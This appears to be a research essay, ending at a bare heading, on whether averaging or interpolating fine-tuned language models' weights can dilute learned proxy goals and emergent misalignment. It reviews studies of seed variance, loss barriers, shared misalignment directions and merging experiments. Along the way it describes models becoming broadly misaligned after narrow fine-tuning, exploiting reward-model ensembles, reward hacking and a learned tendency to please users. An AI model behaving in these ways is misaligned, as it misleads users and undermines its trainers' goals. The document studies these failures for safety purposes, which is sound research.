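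The same set of agents can make mostly shared errors in one test and mostly random errors in another. Averaging would do little to change their shared preference for the gem over the red line. It could help more in the green-line test, where the errors are mostly random, although for agents that start from different random weights, one would have to combine their outputs rather than their weights.

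Only one of 512 agents trained to find a white line was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. Averaging is well suited to removing such a rare preference.

### An example with ten runs

Suppose a test situation separates the intended goal from the proxy. Score a run 1 if it follows the proxy and 0 if it follows the intended goal, so that the right answer is 0. If a share p of runs learn the proxy, the mean score is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1−p). For M independent runs, ignoring the locality term, the expected squared error is

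$$p^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{M}$$

| Share of runs that learn the proxy | One run | Average of ten | Limit with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.04 |

Averaging in nine extra training runs removes nearly three-quarters of the error when 20% of runs learn the proxy, but barely reduces it when 90% do. Averaging helps less than the table shows if the runs are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the error in the 20% case falls only to 0.128.

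Squared error can also make averaging look more effective than it is. The average score of ten runs still has expected value p, so if the combined model takes the proxy action with probability equal to that score, it takes that action as often, on average, as a randomly chosen single run would. In the 20% case, a single run has a one-in-five chance of producing a model that always follows the proxy, while the combined model follows it about one time in five. The combined model may be better or worse, depending on whether one bad action is enough to do the damage.

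If the combined model always takes the higher-scoring action, it follows the majority of its members. In the favourable case, a single run has a 20% chance of producing a proxy-following model, and combining ten runs lowers that to about 2%, with ties split evenly. In the unfavourable case, combining ten runs raises the chance from 90% to 99.9%. Averaging therefore makes the more common outcome nearly certain, even when that outcome is the proxy.

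### Mixing with the original model

The decomposition can't be applied directly to weight interpolation because it assumes that the averaged models are identically distributed, meaning that they come from the same training process and differ only by chance in their seeds, data samples and settings. Under that assumption, the average has the same bias as each member. Weight interpolation violates it because the original model hasn't had the narrow fine-tuning.

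Without that assumption, the bias of an output ensemble is the mean of its members' biases, as an intermediate step in Ramé and colleagues' proof shows. With unequal shares it becomes a weighted mean. To first order, the same holds for a weight average of models that are close together:

$$\text{bias}_{\text{mix}}\approx(1-\alpha)\,\text{bias}_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\text{bias}_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

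Interpolating with the original model can therefore reduce bias, which averaging more runs of the same kind cannot do. Suppose the original model never follows the proxy and 90% of fine-tuning runs do. An equal mixture of the original and one fine-tuned model has a bias of magnitude 0.45, which is 0.2025 when squared. The fine-tuned model's variance of 0.09 is multiplied by α² = 0.25, giving 0.0225. The expected error is the sum of these, 0.225, compared with 0.819 for an average of ten fine-tuned models. Mixing that ten-model average equally with the original gives 0.205, so the extra runs reduce the error only slightly once the original is in the mixture.

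This benefit depends on the original model having the intended goal, and getting it weakens the new skill somewhat. If the original already gives the proxy a score of 0.8, an equal mixture has an expected error of about 0.745, only slightly lower than the error from averaging ten runs.

The equation also implies that if both models err in the same direction, the mixture's bias lies between theirs and can't be smaller than the better model's. The mixture can have less bias than both only when they err in opposite directions, as when an original model refuses too many requests and its fine-tuned version refuses too few. If fine-tuning introduced the proxy, the original model is normally better on the goal, so by this arithmetic the mixture is at best a compromise between the two.

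### How much do language models vary between runs?

The random seed affects what a fine-tuned language model gets right. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small and now old model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Two runs gave the same answer about 98% of the time on a sentiment task, but only 68% of the time on a test of cause and effect.

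Stable accuracy can hide some of this variation. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Averaging depends on such disagreements, but these concern right and wrong answers on benchmarks and provide little evidence about dispositions.

Cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", are closer to dispositions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 of them in two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. Models with the same instruction data should have similar biases if fine-tuning creates them, while models with the same pretraining should if pretraining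 does.

Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and rises as models get closer to their own group relative to the other. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Neither grouping is tight, but grouping by pretrained model also scored higher when the analysis used scores for individual scenarios (0.066 against 0.034), and again in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned.

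Bias scores varied moderately between seeds, slightly more than knowledge-test scores did. Averaging the scores over three seeds gave patterns that correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

Every run that starts from the same pretrained model inherits that model's dispositions, so averaging the runs won't remove them. Something similar happens with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds generalized better than ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The language models still exploited the better ensembles, because all the members made similar errors. Weight averaging allows less variety among the models, since those from separate pretraining runs generally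 can't be averaged.

Experiments on emergent misalignment compare seeds more directly. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. They measured how much lower the insecure-code version of each model scored than the secure-code version on a ten-point alignment scale. These are the models in which at least one seed had a statistically significant gap.

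| Model | First seed | Second seed | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 | 4.42 | both |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34 | 2.29 | second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | second only |

The other seven models showed no significant effect on either seed. The three split results are weaker evidence of large variance than they appear, because all the gaps point the same way and a significance threshold exaggerates the difference between them. For Llama, the effect was present on both seeds and roughly twice as large on one as on the other. The table is consistent with the model largely determining whether misalignment develops and the seed affecting how severe it is, with most of the uncertainty in borderline cases.

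Two seeds are too few to estimate the share of misaligned runs precisely. If both runs are misaligned, the true share could plausibly be as low as 22%, since at that share both would be misaligned 5% of the time. If five out of five are misaligned, the same calculation gives 55%. In the ten-run example, averaging works well at some shares in the two-run range and is nearly useless at others.

Many evaluations don't separate runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment caused by reward hacking, acknowledges that its main error bars pool evaluation scores across runs and so can underestimate run-to-run variance. Its appendix repeats the comparisons with each run as one data point. With four or five runs per condition, the smallest possible p-value in these comparisons is 0.008.

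### Do separate fine-tunes end up in the same place?

If narrow fine-tuning could easily reach a solution that fits the training data without causing broad misalignment, some runs should reach it. To look for such a solution, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under a range of learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data better and was also better aligned than the other. The table gives the largest such gap on each set of questions, on scales from 0 to 100.

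| Questions | Number | Largest gap in alignment | Largest gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the original misalignment study | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Questions designed to reveal harmfulness | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The big gaps on 24 questions are probably noise, because gaps also grew when the team tested smaller subsets of the two larger sets. On the 320 questions, training loss accounted for most of the differences between runs. Runs with higher loss had learned the bad advice less thoroughly and tended to be better aligned (the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84). Zhang and colleagues found no strong alternative solution.

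This is evidence against large variance, although the experiment covered one model and one dataset and varied schedules rather than seeds. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that happen to cause similar misalignment, and we can't tell which from the scores.

The models' internal activations suggest that they have much in common. Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations during misaligned and aligned answers, and took the average difference as a "misalignment direction". *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had very similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. If different datasets lead to similar directions, different seeds on one dataset seem likely to as well.

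Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a similarity of 0.90 between separately trained misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, against a chance level of 0.11. Nadaf also found a small set of directions in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, that distinguish reckless speakers from cautious ones. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Blocking random directions made no difference to misalignment. All the models came from one checkpoint, which made a shared mechanism more likely. But DiWA's runs also share a starting point, and if that starting point already contains a mechanism for misalignment, each run can use it.

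The overlap extends to individual attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 heads by how strongly each pushed the model in its misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models.

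They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but it shows that restoring part of the original model's computation helped. This is closer to interpolating with the original model than to averaging several misaligned models, though it swaps activations rather than mixing weights.

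Much of this evidence comes from the same three kinds of bad advice, and Li and colleagues show that the convergence is weaker with other training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Format seems to be part of the reason. When the bad medical advice was rewritten as code in a Qwen model, the cosine between its direction and that of the ordinary version fell to 0.46.

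Li and colleagues could nevertheless predict much of the resulting behaviour before training. The closer a test prompt was to the harmful training data in the original model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated it on groups of up to 20 prompts, which reduces noise and makes the correlation stronger than it is for single prompts. Even so, an error this predictable from the original model's activations is largely systematic, and training on the same data with another seed would probably reproduce it.

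Changing the data might therefore produce more useful variety than changing the seed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways. When models fail differently, their errors covary less, so averaging models trained on differently presented versions of a task might dilute their separate faults. Averaging would not weaken a proxy that every version rewards, just as reshuffling CoinRun's levels doesn't help if the coin is always at the right-hand end.

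Different directions don't necessarily cancel either. Li and colleagues studied the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

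## Are fine-tuned language models close enough in weight space to average?

The calculations for diluting a proxy treat a weight average as if it were an output ensemble. This would be badly wrong for two separately trained networks, because averaging their weights usually produces a network that performs terribly. According to the third account of weight averaging, the two methods agree when the models' weights are close together.

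### Why closeness matters

For a given input, any score that a network produces is a function f of its weights. Over a small enough region that function is almost linear, and a Taylor expansion shows how far it departs from a straight line. Take the mixture θ(α) as the centre of the expansion, and let Δ again be the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. The original model lies at −αΔ from the centre and the fine-tuned model at (1−α)Δ. With g for the slope of f at the mixture and H for its matrix of second derivatives,

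$$f(\theta_{\text{original}})\approx f(\theta(\alpha))-\alpha\,g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\alpha^2\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

$$f(\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}})\approx f(\theta(\alpha))+(1-\alpha)\,g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

An output ensemble gives the first score a share of 1−α and the second a share of α. The slope terms then cancel, leaving

$$\text{ensemble}-\text{mixture}\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

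Doubling the weight change quadruples this gap. For a given curvature, the gap is largest at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 0 and α = 1. Ramé and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an equal average of any number of models, and the locality term in their decomposition comes from that result.

The gap also depends on the direction of the change, because its last factor measures how sharply the score curves along Δ. Two fine-tuning runs could therefore move the weights equally far and still differ greatly in how well they average. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that random changes to a language model's weights did little harm within a region that grew with the size of the model, but outside it the model's capabilities collapsed. In the worst directions the loss rose sharply, and adversarial fine-tuning moved the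 weights in nearly those directions. They argue that benign fine-tuning inside the region should preserve earlier capabilities, which they take to include safety. Narrow fine-tuning that teaches a proxy by accident is neither random nor adversarial, so it's unclear how far it can move the weights before earlier capabilities collapse.

### Linear connectivity as a practical test

No particular distance counts as close, since the error depends on curvature as well. Ramé and colleagues therefore replaced closeness with a looser requirement, linear connectivity, under which the loss must not rise along the straight line between two models. The usual measure of a rise is the barrier:

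$$\max_{\alpha}\;\Big[L(\theta(\alpha))-(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta_{\text{original}})-\alpha\,L(\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}})\Big]$$

This measure compares each mixture's loss with the weighted mean of the two models' losses. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) instead compares it with the higher of the two losses. The choice matters when one model hasn't learned the task. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0, the fine-tuned model 1.0 and their equal mixture 1.8. The first measure gives a barrier of at least 0.3, because the mean of the two losses is 1.5. The second measure gives no barrier at this mixture, because 1.8 is below 2.0.

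In the image experiments, weight averages closely tracked output ensembles and did slightly better, as long as the runs shared a starting point and used similar training settings. When the settings were very different, or the final layers were initialised differently, some averages did worse than the models they combined.

Constant training loss along the line between two models guarantees very little about behaviour on other data. For example, a model might predict a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both inputs always equal the right answer in training. The original model uses only the first input, with weights (1, 0), and the fine-tuned model uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). Every mixture has weights (1−α, α) and fits the training data perfectly, so there is no loss barrier between the two models. But when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the mixture's output is 1−2α, which falls from 1 at the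 original model to 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the fine-tuned model. If x₁ stands for the intended goal and x₂ for the proxy, the behaviour has reversed, while training loss stayed constant because both goals give the same answers on the training data.

### Two basins in BERT

Until 2022, most evidence on linear connectivity came from image classifiers, and fine-tuning runs that started from the same pretrained network usually turned out to be connected. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that text classifiers could behave differently. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, so the result is now partly of historical interest. But it still shows unusually clearly that the geometry of the weights can reflect which shortcut a model has learned.

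The main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "The pilot thanked the nurse" doesn't imply "The nurse thanked the pilot", although both use the same words. A model can do well on ordinary examples by checking for shared words, so other researchers had built HANS, a test set of pairs where such shortcuts fail. Juneja and colleagues used the HANS pairs in which the second sentence does not follow. A model that relied only on shared words would get every word-overlap pair wrong.

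One study compared 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT that differed only in random seed. It measured the loss on ordinary held-out examples at steps of 0.1 along the line between each pair of copies. The five copies that did best on the word-overlap pairs were well connected to one another, and so were the five that did worst, but lines between the best and the worst crossed loss barriers.

The researchers sorted all 100 copies into groups using a finer measure called the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The ordinary barrier is zero, because no point is higher than the endpoints. But the middle point is 0.2 higher than the points on either side of it, so the convexity gap is 0.2. Clustering by this gap produced two groups, whose mean accuracies appear below in per cent.

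| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 88 | 12 |
| Ordinary examples | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| Word-overlap pairs in HANS | 30.1 | 9.6 |

Neither group had learned the intended rule, so the barrier separated two heuristics. Even the larger group got most of the word-overlap pairs wrong. Its models tended to assume that a sentence implies any clause it contains, so "If the dog barked, the cat ran" would imply "The dog barked". Juneja and colleagues call this group syntax-aware because applying its heuristic, unlike matching words, takes some grasp of syntax.

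The pattern was weaker in their other two tasks. Copies trained to recognise duplicate questions also fell into two groups, but the groups' scores on a harder test were close, at 0.436 and 0.424. With more training, some copies near the boundary moved into the larger group, while copies near the middle of either group became more firmly part of it. In the third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of the 48 copies accounted for all the large barriers, and it generalised better than the rest.

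Group membership also correlated with small differences in ordinary accuracy. The distance between two copies' weights strongly predicted their heuristics too, so it is hard to say whether the barrier or the distance is more fundamental. Clear groups do not always form. RoBERTa, which shares BERT's architecture but had longer pretraining, showed no clear groups and did better on the word-overlap pairs, although the barriers between its copies were about as large as those between BERT copies. Training BERT's final layer first, then the rest of the network, removed most of the clustering.

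The BERT result complicates the idea of averaging several runs. Runs that have learned different proxies stand to gain the most from averaging, but they may also be the ones separated by barriers. Juneja and colleagues suggest that such barriers could explain why weight averaging had worked less well on text classifiers than on image classifiers.

They also found a case where behaviour changed while the loss on ordinary examples stayed flat. They traced curved paths between a copy that relied on word overlap and one that relied on it less. The loss on ordinary examples hardly moved along these paths, but the loss on the word-overlap pairs rose to a peak.

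### Barriers and mechanisms

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of observation into a general claim about image models. The paper counts two models as using similar mechanisms if they ignore the same changes to the input. For instance, two classifiers are similar in this sense if both keep their answer when the background is swapped and both change it when the animal's shape is altered. The paper conjectures that two models that both do well on some data use different mechanisms if a barrier separates them even after their neurons are reordered to match. The researchers confirm this for a small network in a simplified setting and support it with experiments on larger ones.

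In these experiments, researchers added a small box to images in a standard collection of photographs, placing it so that its position indicated the correct class. They trained networks on these images, then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the original and fine-tuned models remained connected on the boxed images and responded similarly to the box. A large learning rate produced a barrier between the two models, and the fine-tuned model ignored the box. A barrier also appeared when every image in the original training had a box, because the original model had learned nothing about the photographs themselves and fine-tuning had to replace its mechanism.

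Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data can leave the old mechanism almost intact. In one comparison, researchers trained a model on images, 60% of which had boxes, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. They also tried their own method, which raises the loss along the line back to the original model and makes the model's internal responses to boxed and box-free images more similar. Accuracies are in per cent. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box.

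| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that creates a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Different photograph, original box | 83.4 | 8.8 |

The two models look equally good on images without the box. When an image has a box, the first model still bases its prediction on the box, even if the photograph shows something else.

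Whether this persistence is desirable depends on the original mechanism. If a language model had the intended goal before narrow fine-tuning and remains connected to its fine-tuned version, the goal may well survive. But if the model had already learned to please its users, later training on honest answers could leave that tendency in place where the new examples don't test it. Interpolating back towards the original model would then strengthen the wrong goal. In the box experiment, Lubana and colleagues removed the unwanted mechanism by moving away from the region connected to the original model, whereas interpolation stays on the line between the original and fine-tuned models.

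The conjecture doesn't work in reverse, so two models with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues point out that any two solutions of a set of linear equations can be interpolated, however differently they reach the answer, as in the example with x₁ and x₂. They suggest that two different mechanisms are more likely to be connected when they are similarly complex. The absence of a barrier is therefore least reassuring when a proxy is about as complex as the intended goal. A barrier indicates that some mechanism has changed, but it doesn't identify which one. The change might involve only the new skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach.

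### The line from the original to its descendant

The BERT copies were fine-tuned separately from the same original model. Whether an intended goal survives narrow fine-tuning concerns a different line in weight space, from the original model to a fine-tuned copy. BERT can't be used to test that line because its final layer is random before fine-tuning, so the original model can't do the task. Lubana and colleagues tested this kind of line, but with image classifiers.

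A fine-tuned model is often closer in weight space to the original than to a sibling fine-tuned from the same original. If two siblings' weight changes are equally long and at right angles, the siblings are √2 times as far from each other as either is from the original. For the same curvature, the error from averaging the siblings is then twice the error from averaging either one with the original. Siblings equally far from the original are closer to each other than to the original only if the cosine between their weight changes is above 0.5. A barrier between siblings therefore doesn't imply a barrier between either sibling and the original.

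Unlike separately trained models, fine-tuned language models share almost all of their training history and differ only by the last update. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) explains that this shared history and the models' large size make a low-loss line between them more plausible, though neither guarantees that an arbitrary pair will merge safely. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) tested this directly and reports that loss changed smoothly along the line between base and post-trained student models in all three of its set-ups. The question about goals concerns the same line, but this result is only about loss.

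Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, used a coarser method of moving back towards the original model. They trained OLMo 2 language models further on mathematics, then restored selected attention heads to their earlier weights. In the 7-billion-parameter model, restoring about 15% of the heads raised accuracy by up to 4%, and restoring as many as 60% did no significant harm. The skill evidently didn't need all of the weight change, but they measured only benchmark scores, so the results don't show where in the weights a proxy would be.

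### Recent evidence from transformers

Models from separate pretraining runs are much harder to average. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, so two similar networks can have their neurons in different orders. Averaging their weights directly mixes neurons that do unrelated jobs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also allow other changes that preserve their output, such as rotating the internal coordinates that all their layers share. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used these transformations to align separately trained models. They found little or no loss barrier on the straight line in weight space between two GPT-2 models or between two image transformers.

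*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the method by adjusting both models instead of only one. The table gives the barriers Li and Shen measured between separately trained Pythia language models.

| Parameters | Direct interpolation | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
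| 410 million | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |

Perplexity is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 4.60 multiplies perplexity by about 100, and a barrier of 0.23 raises it by about 26%. Pythia's barrier stayed low at 6.9 billion parameters, but OLMo-7B's was much higher, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

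*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports a less encouraging outcome. In a search over many seeds and orderings of the attention heads, models retrained from new starting weights were linearly connected only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or on WikiText-103, a large collection of articles. Li and Shen also learned continuous transformations and optimised them directly for low loss along the line, which may explain much of the difference. In both cases, researchers have to construct the connectivity between separately trained models.

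Some recent results concern curved paths between models, which are less relevant to averaging. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) connected separately trained image generators, and separately trained image-and-text models, by moving a few layers at a time and retraining after each move. An equal average of two models is the midpoint of the straight line between them, and it can perform terribly even if a low-loss curve connects the models. Yao and colleagues note that straight low-loss lines usually require either alignment between the models or shared early training. An original model and its descendant always share early training.

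Publicly released models provide a rougher test, because nobody trained them with merging in mind. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged groups of up to 12 versions with six methods and scored the results on 16 benchmarks. Only the simplest method, task arithmetic, gave reliable gains over the base model and the individual versions, and these were generally below 1% on average. Their version of this method adds every fine-tuned version's full weight change to the base model, which can move the merged model further from the base than an average would. The gains suggest that these fine-tuned versions are close enough to combine, at least for benchmark skills, but that combining them isn't very useful.

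Adapters might seem safer than full fine-tuning because they are so much smaller. An adapter limits the directions in which the weights can move, however, and not how far they move, so a long enough training run could still take a model out of the nearly linear region. Interpolating with the original only means scaling the adapter's update, but averaging two adapters requires more care. Each one stores its change as a product BA of two thin matrices, and averaging the matrices separately gives

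$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2}=\frac{B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1}{4}$$

Neither training run produced the last two products, which combine half of one adapter with half of the other. Averaging the complete products avoids this problem, though two adapters may still use incompatible directions. Hitit and colleagues mention KnOTS, a method that first aligns adapter updates in a shared set of directions to make them more compatible.

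### Does behaviour change evenly along the line?

Low loss shows that a mixture works as a language model, but the proposal also requires it to behave usefully. Borodin and colleagues tested this for skills. They trained OLMo 2 models further on mathematics, instructions, code or general text, then mixed pairs of siblings, varying the mixing weight in steps of 0.1. Plotting a mixture's score on one sibling's speciality against its score on the other's shows whether it does better or worse than a linear trade-off.

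For mathematics paired with instructions or general text, the result depended on the amount of pretraining. After 20 billion tokens, mixtures of 1-billion-parameter models did worse than a straight trade-off. After 400 billion they roughly matched it, and after 4 trillion they did slightly better. Mixtures of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 4 and 5 trillion tokens, did clearly better. This trend is a reason to expect averaging to work in current models, which are larger and have had more pretraining than BERT. However, the evidence comes from one family of models, and training one model on both kinds of data still worked better than mixing two models.

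Models fine-tuned on opposed preferences are closer to the case of two goals. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) mixes two motion-generation models fine-tuned from the same starting point, one to favour adversarial scenarios and the other to favour realistic ones. The mixtures scored above the straight line between the two models' scores. That suits someone who wants some of each preference, but a trainer wants the intended goal without any of the proxy.

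Reasoning styles can change unevenly as two models are mixed. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) mixes a model trained on multiple-choice questions with one trained on free-form questions and tracks the mixtures' reasoning strategies. Most strategies shifted smoothly with the mixing ratio, but several crossed over at around an equal mixture on one set of general-knowledge questions, and nearly all changed dramatically on a set of mathematics problems. Gradual changes on some questions and abrupt ones on others are what one would expect if the flip point α* varies between situations. Emergent misalignment can also fall steeply under mixing.

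*The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports a sharper change when merging models that answer directly with models that reason at length first. Reasoning ability emerges over part of the range of α instead of growing in proportion to it, which the paper calls a phase transition. The paper proposes that merged models approximate the checkpoints between the direct model and the thinking model in training, with more of the direct model corresponding to an earlier checkpoint.

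If that hypothesis also holds for narrow fine-tuning, the order in which a model learns things matters. If a model learned the skill first and the proxy later, a range of mixtures would have the skill without the proxy. But in CoinRun, going right is probably among the first behaviors that earn reward, so an agent rolled back far enough to lose that habit would hardly be able to play.

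## What happens to emergent misalignment when the model is averaged with a benign one?

The closest existing test of the proposal uses emergent misalignment in place of a proxy goal. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) mixed misaligned language models with benign ones. They separately measured how much remained of the narrow bad behaviour that fine-tuning had taught and of the broad misalignment that came with it, so their results show which disappears first.

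### How the experiment worked

Zhou and Rodolà used four adapters that Turner and colleagues had released in 2025 for research on emergent misalignment. Two came from training on bad medical advice and two from training on risky financial advice. Each pair had one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers mixed each adapter with a second one, the partner, which in the main experiment came from fine-tuning on an unrelated, harmless task:

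$$\theta=\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{misaligned}}+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{partner}}$$

α is the misaligned adapter's share. (Zhou and Rodolà report the partner's share, λ, which is 1 − α.) They also rescaled the partner's weight change in each part of the network to match the size of the misaligned adapter's, so that a given α meant the same degree of dilution with any partner. The misaligned change shrinks by a factor of α, exactly as it would in weight interpolation. The difference is the last term, which interpolation doesn't have.

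Zhou and Rodolà measured broad misalignment with eight general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world and what a bored user should do. To measure the narrow behaviour, they moved the same questions into the training domain. In the financial version, for instance, the bored user is waiting in a bank. They trust the medical results more because the medical questions came with the adapters, whereas they had to write the financial ones themselves.

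Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The original models gave no misaligned answers to either set of questions. The main measure, retention, is the mixture's rate of misaligned answers as a percentage of the undiluted adapter's rate.

### When one parent is misaligned, and when both are

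The table shows how much broad misalignment survived in each model family. With a misaligned partner, 100% would mean that the mixture misbehaved at the weighted mean of its two parents' rates.

| α | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, benign partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 51% | 30% | 84% | 86% |
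| 0.7 | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 96% | 91% |

Averaging with a benign model almost eliminated broad misalignment by α = 0.5, while the narrow behaviour faded more slowly. For Qwen's medical adapter at α = 0.6, 37% of the narrow behaviour remained, compared with 10% of the broad misalignment. Across four adapters and seven values of α, a significantly larger share of the narrow behaviour remained in 22 of the 28 combinations, and the reverse never occurred. Most of the other six were at α = 0.9, where little had changed, or at low α, where both behaviours had nearly gone.

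Those 28 results are less independent than their number suggests, because they come from four adapters and sets of eight questions. The main sweeps used about 1,400 coherent answers per measurement, or roughly 175 per question. Nadaf points out that answers to the same question are correlated, so treating them as independent exaggerates the sample size. The exact percentages are also uncertain. In a separate comparison with about a third as many answers, plain mixing in Qwen at α = 0.75 retained 36% of the broad misalignment instead of 51%. The order of fading was more consistent. Zhou and Rodolà repeated the Llama tests with a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter as partners, which brought the total to 44 significant gaps out of 56, again with no reversals.

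The result of averaging two misaligned models is more informative about the theories. An equal mixture of the medical and financial adapters kept 95% of the broad misalignment in Qwen and 92% in Llama, with each adapter at half strength. Half strength leaves only about 1% when the partner is benign, so two adapters that worked independently should have produced very little misalignment. The two weight changes must reinforce each other, even though they came from training on different topics.

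The feature-diversity and variance accounts predict this for a fault that both models share. In a smaller Qwen model, Haseeb and Tahir found a possible reason for the overlap. They replaced one misaligned model's outputs with another's at the three attention heads that ranked highly in all their misaligned models. On average, the transplanted outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own outputs on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, which would let two adapters push in the same direction.

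Some pairs of misaligned models would combine less well, since training on medical advice and training on insecure code produced unrelated misalignment directions in the Olmo model that Li and colleagues tested. Nadaf added four adapters trained on bad data, including one trained on code, and the sum raised the probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four adapters did individually. That measure is hard to interpret, though, because training on a mixture of harmless data raised it almost as much as training on the bad mixture.

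### When neither parent has the behaviour

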